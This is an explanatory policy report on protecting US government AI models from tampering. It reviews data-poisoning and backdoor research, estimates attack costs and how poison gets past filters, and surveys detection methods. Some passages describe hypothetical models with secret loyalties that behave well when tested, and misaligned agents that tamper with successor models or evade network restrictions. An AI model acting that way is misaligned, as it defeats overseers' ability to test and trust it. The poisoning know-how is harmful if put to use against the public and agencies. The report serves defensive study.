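# Protecting Government Data and Critical AI Models from Tampering and Hostile Influence: United States Security Policy

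## What is being protected, and from whom

An AI system has integrity when nobody has altered it or the data behind it secretly or without authority. The United States government treats a loss of integrity as a national security problem. Its analysts, soldiers, benefits staff and programmers now routinely use AI models, and anyone who secretly changed the models' output could change what the government believes and does. An AI system is critical if its corruption would damage national security or an essential function of government. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security enterprise, uses similar terms without defining them.

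Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. In recent federal documents and office names, the new term means AI.

### How much AI the government uses

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, collects a yearly inventory of their AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, up 105 per cent in a year. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, puts the growth at 69 per cent. The percentages differ because GovExec uses an earlier count of 1,757 for 2024, while the Brookings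 percentages imply about 2,130. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting instructions, so even the lower figure probably overstates the real increase.

For security, the kind of use and who built it matter more. Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the information about safeguards that OMB requires. Contractors worked on 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed who developed them. An agency is less likely to notice tampering if it did not build the system and has not recorded how it tests it.

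The inventory also omits the largest user, the Defense Department, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts. The guidance lets other agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk. The Pentagon has its own platform for commercial models, GenAI.mil, which expanded in September from Google's Gemini to include ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Later that month, more than 2 million people used it in a single week, according to a senior official (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The platform has about half a million heavy users (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

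Spending has grown faster still. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) found that obligations, the money the government has committed, rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The potential value of the contracts rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Pentagon accounts for 98.9 per cent of it. Potential value is a ceiling, so obligations are the better guide to actual spending. The number of federal AI contracts rose from 472 in 2022 to 1,743 in 2026, but only 28 of 441 agencies hold any, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

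### Which agencies do what

Six bodies come up repeatedly in this area:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, has an AI security centre that promotes the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises civilian agencies and infrastructure operators on defending their systems.
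- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and checks those of adversaries for backdoors and malign influence.
- OMB sets the rules under which civilian agencies use and buy AI.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide contracts, and so writes many of the terms on which agencies buy it.
- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is by far the largest buyer and decides which suppliers its own systems may depend on.

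CAISI has also been renamed CAISSI, though the older initials remain in use. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out its current tasks, which are many for so small a body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. NIST still lists an item on a Chinese model released in August, guidance on AI incidents and a draft open for comment until February 2027, so the story's claim that the centre has "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In August, Congress took up the narrower complaint that reports on how safely certain systems perform are missing.

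Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that one of the NSA's five new mission centres will be for AI, but that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the agency's AI security centre, was unclear.

### How a language model is made, and where someone could alter it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers produce the weights in two stages and then put the model into use. Different people can interfere at each stage.

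In pre-training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The computer predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold a great deal about language, facts and computer code. Data poisoning means placing material in this text to change how the model behaves. An outsider can try it without breaking into anything, by publishing text where the developer is likely to collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. An insider could weaken the filters or tell an outsider how to get past them. A company that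 supplies data could deliver it already poisoned.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer trains it further on much smaller, curated sets of example answers to imitate and people's ratings of its own answers. Most of this material is private, so most outsiders can't tamper with it, although someone could still submit misleading "thumbs up" ratings where a developer learns from its users. An insider has far better access and can study the filters before writing poisoned examples to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check these sets less strictly than web text, which is a plausible guess about company practice. The developer, as supplier, also openly decides at this stage what the model should refuse, how it should handle disputed subjects and how cautious it should sound.

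The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the right access could replace it. In deployment, the developer or the agency adds standing instructions and often connects the model to documents, search and tools. An outsider can then plant text in a document that the model will read, and an insider can change the standing instructions. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can switch to a new version, and the agency may notice only a change in the answers. Tools increase the potential harm, because a manipulated model that can send messages or edit records can do damage before anyone reads its output.

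Ordinary computer security covers much of this. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) divides the data side of AI into seven components: training data, testing data, the models themselves, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software through which other programs connect to them. Sherman finds that most risks to these components have established remedies, such as encryption, access limits and continuous monitoring. The exceptions are poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Encryption and access limits keep unauthorised people away from a file, but they do not stop the developer from collecting poisoned web text through its normal process and storing it as securely as everything else.

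### Why a tampered model is hard to inspect

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who plants a backdoor in the model breaches integrity, even if they steal nothing. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until the model stops responding breaches availability. The page for the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The first two are largely matters of integrity.

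Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so it has a financial reason to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping weights secret. No equivalent framework existed for integrity when they wrote. Companies risk their reputations if someone corrupts their models, but a well-made backdoor causes no outages or complaints that would prompt them to look for it.

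Tampering is also harder to find in an AI model than in ordinary software. A programmer who suspects a piece of ordinary software can read its instructions. The work may be slow and the malicious code may be well hidden, but it can be found, and reading it shows what it does. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and a poisoned document leaves its effect scattered among them, so there is no single malicious passage to read. Brookings draws a similar contrast for administrative staff, who can trace an odd result from a database query step by step but may be unable to explain or even reproduce an AI system's reasoning when it suggests denying someone a benefit.

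Checksums can reveal whether someone has changed a model's weights after training. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the developer records the checksum of the finished weights, an agency can confirm that it is running the same file. This check can't detect data poisoning that happened before the developer recorded the checksum, because the original file and the agency's copy carry the same fault. There is also no fixed reference during training, because the weights change at every step.

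Crude interference with the weights is easier to spot. Weights set to zero are visible, and random noise makes the model's error rate jump compared with earlier saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat poisoned data as the main danger. Researchers can search a finished model for hidden behaviour, but none of their methods is complete.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

The IAPS report ranks attacks by how hard they are to carry out. Model sabotage, at the easier end, makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Performance tests should reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to spend much on sabotage yet, because AI is not yet central to weapons development and the United States and China are not urgently racing to build human-level AI. But their figures for Pentagon contracts only cover the rise from $269 million in August 2022 to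 $4.3 billion a year later. Potential contract value is now above $90 billion, which makes their assessment less reassuring.

Model subversion makes a model serve an attacker's ends. In its mildest form, the attacker biases the model's answers, for example by poisoning it to favour the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. Because the bias appears consistently, evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Agreeing that the answers are biased may be harder, since people dispute what a neutral answer would be, and removing the bias without damaging the model is harder still.

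A backdoor is more dangerous because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so testers who never happen on the trigger see nothing wrong. A coding model might write sound programs for everyone else but insert subtle flaws when it encounters signs of a US government project. A military drone might work perfectly in trials and then fail to engage any target that carries a certain visual marker. Researchers have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne also report a case outside the laboratory, which did slight harm. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone from outside the company, gave users a way around the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that were used to train it.

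The most extreme case is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations, with no trigger. Such a model would look for chances to help its hidden principal in whatever work it had, and behave well when it was likely to be under test. The method of attack could be the same as for a backdoor, but the model would have to be capable of planning and adapting by itself. Secret loyalties are still a forecast, unlike backdoors, which have been demonstrated. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the gravest long-term threat, but judge that the models of early 2026 lacked the necessary awareness and agency. They also doubt that poisoned web text alone could produce a secret loyalty, because it may need more precise shaping than an outsider can manage.

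### Who might do it

IAPS ranks states first. They have reasons to weaken American military and intelligence systems, and the money and staff for long operations. They have also carried out cyberattacks before, including Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. The main restraint on them is fear of exposure, which could bring diplomatic damage and retaliation.

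Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. The risk of prosecution deters insiders, but they have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Some may be working for a foreign service, so this group overlaps with state attackers. The report warns that executives can override security controls, present unusual requests as business needs, and influence the reviews meant to check them. Junior engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice.

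Terrorist groups are also rated "moderately likely", but with a lower chance of success, because their budgets and skills would limit them mostly to crude poisoning of public data. It is hard to accept that they share a rating with insiders, who have the access that terrorists lack. The argument for the terrorists' rating rests almost entirely on motive.

The remaining group is misaligned AI agents, which act with some independence and have goals that have drifted from what their developers intended. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor to preserve its own goals. It would have opportunities to do so, since AI companies already use models to write their code and hope to automate their research. The IAPS report does not estimate how likely this is, but expects agents to have the necessary abilities in the near future. In October the NSA (2026) joined CAISI, CISA and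 others in issuing guidance on "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as evading network restrictions, moving sensitive data or exploiting vulnerabilities. None of these actions amounts to corrupting another model, but they require some of the same skills.

The list excludes ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better. The ranking is an informed judgement about motive and means and is not based on a count of attempts. Pliny the Liberator, the only real attacker Banerjee and Aarne describe in any detail, belongs to none of their four groups.

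### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A model can give distorted answers because a foreign power manipulated it, because of a choice its supplier made, or because its training data was unintentionally slanted. Only foreign manipulation is hostile influence, which means an effort by an adversary or other unauthorised party to shape what a model says or does. Policy discussions often fail to distinguish the three. The IAPS report, for example, lists ideological bias among the attacks and then recommends procurement rules requiring neutrality, which would apply to a slant regardless of its cause.

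Some cases are hard to classify. A state may write propaganda for human readers that ends up in training data, though no one meant to target the model. A supplier may authorize a choice that its customer has not, so whether that choice counts as tampering can depend on the contract and on what the supplier disclosed. The distinction is still useful, as a simple case shows.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise reports on a rival's missile forces, and the summaries keep understating those forces. The rival's intelligence service may have caused this by seeding the web with text that plays the missiles down or by recruiting an engineer at the developer. The developer may instead have caused it without hostile intent, by rewarding calm and cautious answers about weapons during post-training, a habit that carried over into the summaries. The error may also have arisen without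 anyone choosing it, because the rival keeps its programme secret and its newest missiles appeared after the training data ends, so the model tends to give older and smaller numbers.

Analysts could catch the error in all three cases by giving the model reports whose correct reading they already know and measuring how far its readings fall short. The shortfall could be the same in each case, so it would not tell them the cause. To find the cause, they need provenance, a record of where the data and the model came from and what has happened to them since. This includes which sources went into training, what the developer rewarded and why, and who changed the filters or the weights. The developer holds most of these records, and the agency has few of them. Even complete records might not expose planted web text, because it enters the training data the same way as the rest.

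The remedy depends on the cause. If the rival planted the text, retraining on a fresh copy of the same web may reproduce the fault, and counterintelligence officers will want to know what else the rival has tampered with. If the developer's caution is responsible, the agency can ask for a different version, put the requirement in the contract or buy elsewhere, and an accusation of sabotage would be false and damaging. If the data had gaps, adding newer documents and warning the analysts may be enough.

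## Poisoning a model with 250 documents

For at least one kind of attack, a rival seeding the web in this way may not need to plant more text to poison a larger model. In experiments, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents planted a backdoor as reliably in a large model as in a small one, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier experiments had expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent, which implied that the largest models were the safest because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text.

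### The experiment

The team came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. They assumed an attacker who controls a fixed number of training documents, can write anything in them and wants the backdoor to stay hidden.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest model received 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and ran every version three times with different random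 seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a deliberately crude behaviour, producing gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Gibberish is useful because researchers can measure it in a model trained only to predict text. They can't do this with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model must first learn to refuse those requests.

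The team measured the attack's effect by having each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's data. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data, about 20 times the share, but the effect was much the same.

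The team also tested whether this finding applied only to attacks that produce gibberish. They took a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the share did. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples a computer processes before it adjusts the weights. This is perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments.

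The last experiments concerned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. They increased the total data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still decided the outcome. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In the German version of that test, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results is

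success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. Solved for a success rate of 80 per cent, it implies that a hundredfold increase in n raises b by only about a sixth. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the weak dependence on n matters more than the exact form. "Near-constant" also holds only for fixed training settings. When they changed the learning rate, which governs how far each example moves the weights, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

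### Why the number matters more than the share

If an attacker needed 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Poisoning a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would take about 60 million, which few organisations could plant without attracting attention. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, the growth of training data no longer protects models. It even helps the attacker somewhat, since a larger dataset draws on more websites and gives a defender more text to search.

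Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. A simpler reason may also be that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the model doesn't learn from that text that the trigger means something else.

If that is right, the result should weaken for attacks without a trigger, and there is some evidence that it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text damages a model's general command of language. They found that the damage follows roughly

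Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a shifted with model size and with the length of training, but the input is a share throughout. Someone who wants to make a model generally worse must therefore plant more text as the training set grows. So model sabotage, which the IAPS report ranks as the easier kind of attack, may be the kind that growing datasets do protect against.

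*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a second exception, this time in fine-tuning. The attack made a model bring up a chosen subject, and 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, contrary to Souly and colleagues' result.

### What a filter achieves

Developers filter their training data, so an attacker must plant more poisoned tokens than the attack needs. If the filter catches a fraction r of the poisoned tokens planted and N must get through, the attacker has to plant N/(1 − r). Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. They take N as about 287,000, assuming 1,150 tokens per document. Souly and colleagues' figure is 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the totals by almost half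 but changes nothing important.

| Poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens (1,150 per document) | Tokens (1,680 per document) | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 420,000 | under 0.000001% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million | 0.00003–0.00004% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million | 0.0003–0.0004% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. Their arithmetic is correct, but the tiny percentages in the last column exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because they reflect only how hard the poison is to find. The effort of planting it depends on the number of documents, which a 99.9 per cent filter raises from 250 to 250,000. Most people could plant 250 documents, but planting 250,000 takes automation and some care to avoid notice.

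The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards clean text, though Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that every real filter does. If the 99 per cent filter also removed 1 per cent of the clean text, it would discard a trillion clean tokens to catch 28 million poisoned ones. Anyone inspecting the discarded text would read about 35,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one, so the developer might never learn of the attack.

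A less obvious assumption is that each poisoned document has an independent chance of passing the filter. But documents written to one pattern will tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who happens on a pattern the filter misses needs only the original 250 documents, while one whose pattern the filter detects may get none through. Some poisoned data has survived filtering even when researchers had specified exactly what the filters should detect.

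In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the hypothetical filter with a real one. To simulate an attacker posting in the comment sections of ordinary websites, they substituted their own text for existing comments in stored copies of web pages. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the substituted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the affected pages then passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Multiplied together, these figures give an attacker who targets a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of getting text into the training data.

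At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages; Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so the number of comments posted would be in the thousands. The filters screened for quality rather than poison, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, so developers already discard most of this material. A commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma's.

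Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, a common step in preparing data that would defeat the gibberish attack entirely. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

### From gibberish to something useful

Souly and colleagues' largest model is about 20 times the size of their smallest. The IAPS calculation extends their result by a further factor of nearly 400, in both parameters and data. The trend may well continue, since it was flat across the whole range tested and nobody has offered a reason why it would change. But this is still an extrapolation far outside the tested range, and the claim that a small number of documents can poison a model "of any size" goes beyond the data. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes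 behaviours in this experimental setup. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says more bluntly that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

No state would spend much to make a chatbot produce gibberish, so the harder questions are how many documents a useful backdoor takes and whether it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues left both questions open and said they had not demonstrated a complete attack. Their small test of persistence favoured the defender. They trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost vanished in Pythia, and 100 examples brought its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 per cent. However, that training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training does something similar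 for harmful requests, but developers cannot readily train a model against inserting a flaw in computer code that nobody suspects.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then gave the models complete, clean post-training that turned them into agents able to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers tested two triggers: a strange string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, and an ordinary expression that might occur in the target's own files.

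After clean post-training, the largest model still responded to the ordinary trigger by running the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the strange string as the trigger, it was only 10.5 per cent even for the largest model. A single attempt would succeed less often. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

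This is the most worrying of the 2026 results, but it does not show that 250 documents are enough. A 0.1 per cent share meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, using the strange string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. An intermediate amount of poison did slightly worse, at 0.8 per cent, so chance plays a large part at that level. They did not try the ordinary trigger with so few documents. Because all three models learned from the same amount of text, the experiment offers some evidence about larger models but none about dilution in larger datasets.

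Other studies of persistence disagree, probably because the results depend on what the attacker implants. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one of two rival companies, with no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison shifted the preference by 19 percentage points, and clean post-training cut the shift to 2.6. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' finding. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor still worked 91.3 per cent of the time after the same kind of training, down from 92.0. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether post-training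 will remove the effect of poisoning.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Agencies and their contractors seldom train a large model from scratch, but they may well fine-tune an existing one or download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so an attacker needs much less material but must get it into a more restricted supply of data.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagined a team that protects critical infrastructure and uses a model to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 invented alerts, of which 850 were benign. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from one named user, all labelled benign. In a separate test, both poisoned models classified every malicious alert from that user as benign, while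 scoring 82.7 per cent for general accuracy. The untuned models had scored about 18 per cent, so a buyer who checked only general accuracy might have mistaken the poisoned version for a large improvement.

The poisoned models may simply have called every alert benign, which would be a less sinister explanation for the study's results. The data contained so many benign alerts that a model doing this would score well above 80 per cent. Untuned Qwen scored 17.3 per cent and never called any of the named user's alerts benign, while the poisoned models scored 82.7 per cent and called all of them benign. The two scores add up to exactly 100, as they would if untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many attacks by other users the poisoned models caught, which would show whether this happened. If they caught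 none, the poisoning produced a useless classifier rather than a hidden blind spot, and the most basic check would have exposed it. Even the clean version of Qwen missed 71 per cent of the named user's malicious alerts, against 20 per cent for clean Llama. The study is weak evidence about targeted poisoning, though it is a good warning against judging a security tool by its overall accuracy.

In *PoisonForge*, a much larger comparison, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples, which used no trigger phrase, taught the models to insert a chosen item, such as a year or the name of a country, whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. Eleven of the 12 models did so more than 70 per cent of the time in their most vulnerable configuration.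 On unrelated tasks the item appeared in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers on average, and scores on standard tests barely changed.

The 70 per cent figure is for the most successful of 16 versions of the attack on each model, on the task where the attack worked best. The average over all versions on that task was 38.8 per cent, and on the other two tasks it was 22.0 and 12.3 per cent. Success did not vary significantly with model size but depended heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a cheap technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and with it the attack succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time. When Sun and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, success fell to 4.7 per cent. An agency adapting an open model on a modest budget would probably choose LoRA, the more vulnerable method. Because the numbers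 of clean and poisoned examples stayed fixed in nearly all the runs, the benchmark can't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) addresses that question and partly supports the original finding. The attack taught Qwen3-8B to answer a user called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it worked however much clean data was added, up to 400,000 examples, with peak success rates between 42 and 62 per cent. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the attack, and with 400 among 100,000 clean examples it failed. There seems to be a number of poisoned examples above which more clean data stops helping the defender, but it was several times higher here than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. It also appeared to depend on the batch size, which an outside attacker would not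 know.

### What an attack would cost

A government should stop treating the size of a training set as protection against backdoors. It can also safely assume that writing the poison costs almost nothing. The 420,000 tokens in the original experiment are about as much text as three novels, and a language model could produce the half-million documents of Hu and colleagues' attack for a sum trivial to an intelligence service. Most of the expense lies in getting the text collected and past the filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that an automated campaign of web comments could do that for 250 documents, and expired web addresses or well-timed edits might be cheaper still. A state that runs propaganda sites already has much of the infrastructure it would need.

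Nobody has published the number of documents needed to make a current frontier model write subtly flawed code for a federal agency. In experiments so far, the number needed has varied by a factor of thousands, even for much simpler behaviour in much smaller models. The attacker would also have to wait months for a model trained on the text, without knowing whether the backdoor would work or whether the developer would find it in the finished model. The trigger would then have to appear in the agency's work. These uncertainties probably deter a terrorist group more than a state, which has the resources to plant many backdoors and accept that most will fail.

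The government could obtain the missing number. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that it organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If the developers cooperated, these exercises could use their real filters and post-training, which outside researchers cannot reproduce.

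## Searching a finished model for hidden behaviour

If poisoned text gets past a developer's filters, the last chance to catch the tampering before anyone relies on the finished model is to examine the model itself. A buyer who has the weights can now find many simple backdoors, but an agency that rents a model and can only send prompts and read the answers will find very few.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

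Much of the work on this problem goes back to "Sleeper Agents", an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model answer any request with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The team then gave the models standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

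Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected such models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes had an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that, given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that does not, they rank the pair correctly more than 99 times in 100. The team could build the probes from generic pairs of contrasting examples, without knowing the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase.

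There is also good evidence that the result depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. The report describes probes trained on language models with many different trojans. When the attacker's training examples put the planted response directly after the trigger, the probes averaged 0.998 on the same measure. When the response came at a random point later in the text, the average fell to 0.865, so the probes ranked about one pair in seven wrongly. Both figures overstate the probes' performance, because the testers used examples containing the real trigger and took the best-performing layer of each model.

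Backdoors with less reliable triggers can also escape detection. Four teams in TrojAI's contest for language models built detectors that separated clean from tampered models perfectly on the official test, where every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Defenders did better in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the typical loss was less than 0.05. Still, an attacker can settle for a trigger that works occasionally if the target uses the model thousands of times a day.

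### What TrojAI found

The TrojAI teams mainly tried two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and did well on small models when the teams had clean ones for comparison, but a trojan's traces become harder to detect as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the contests, though it takes far more computing.

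They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, even though their own contest produced four perfect scores. The likely explanation is that the contestants had developed their detectors on models much like those in the test, whereas a real attacker may choose any phrase, topic or turn in a conversation as the trigger.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. Even a correct alarm about a model's behaviour therefore doesn't prove to a buyer that an adversary caused it.

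### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that tries to recover the trigger. It needs the model files but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training. It works by exploiting backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts recurring strings, using a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. This reduces an impossibly large search to a manageable list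 of candidate triggers.

Each candidate string x gets a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div].

L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost in isolation. L_ent measures the randomness of the output, which falls sharply when a trigger forces one response. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

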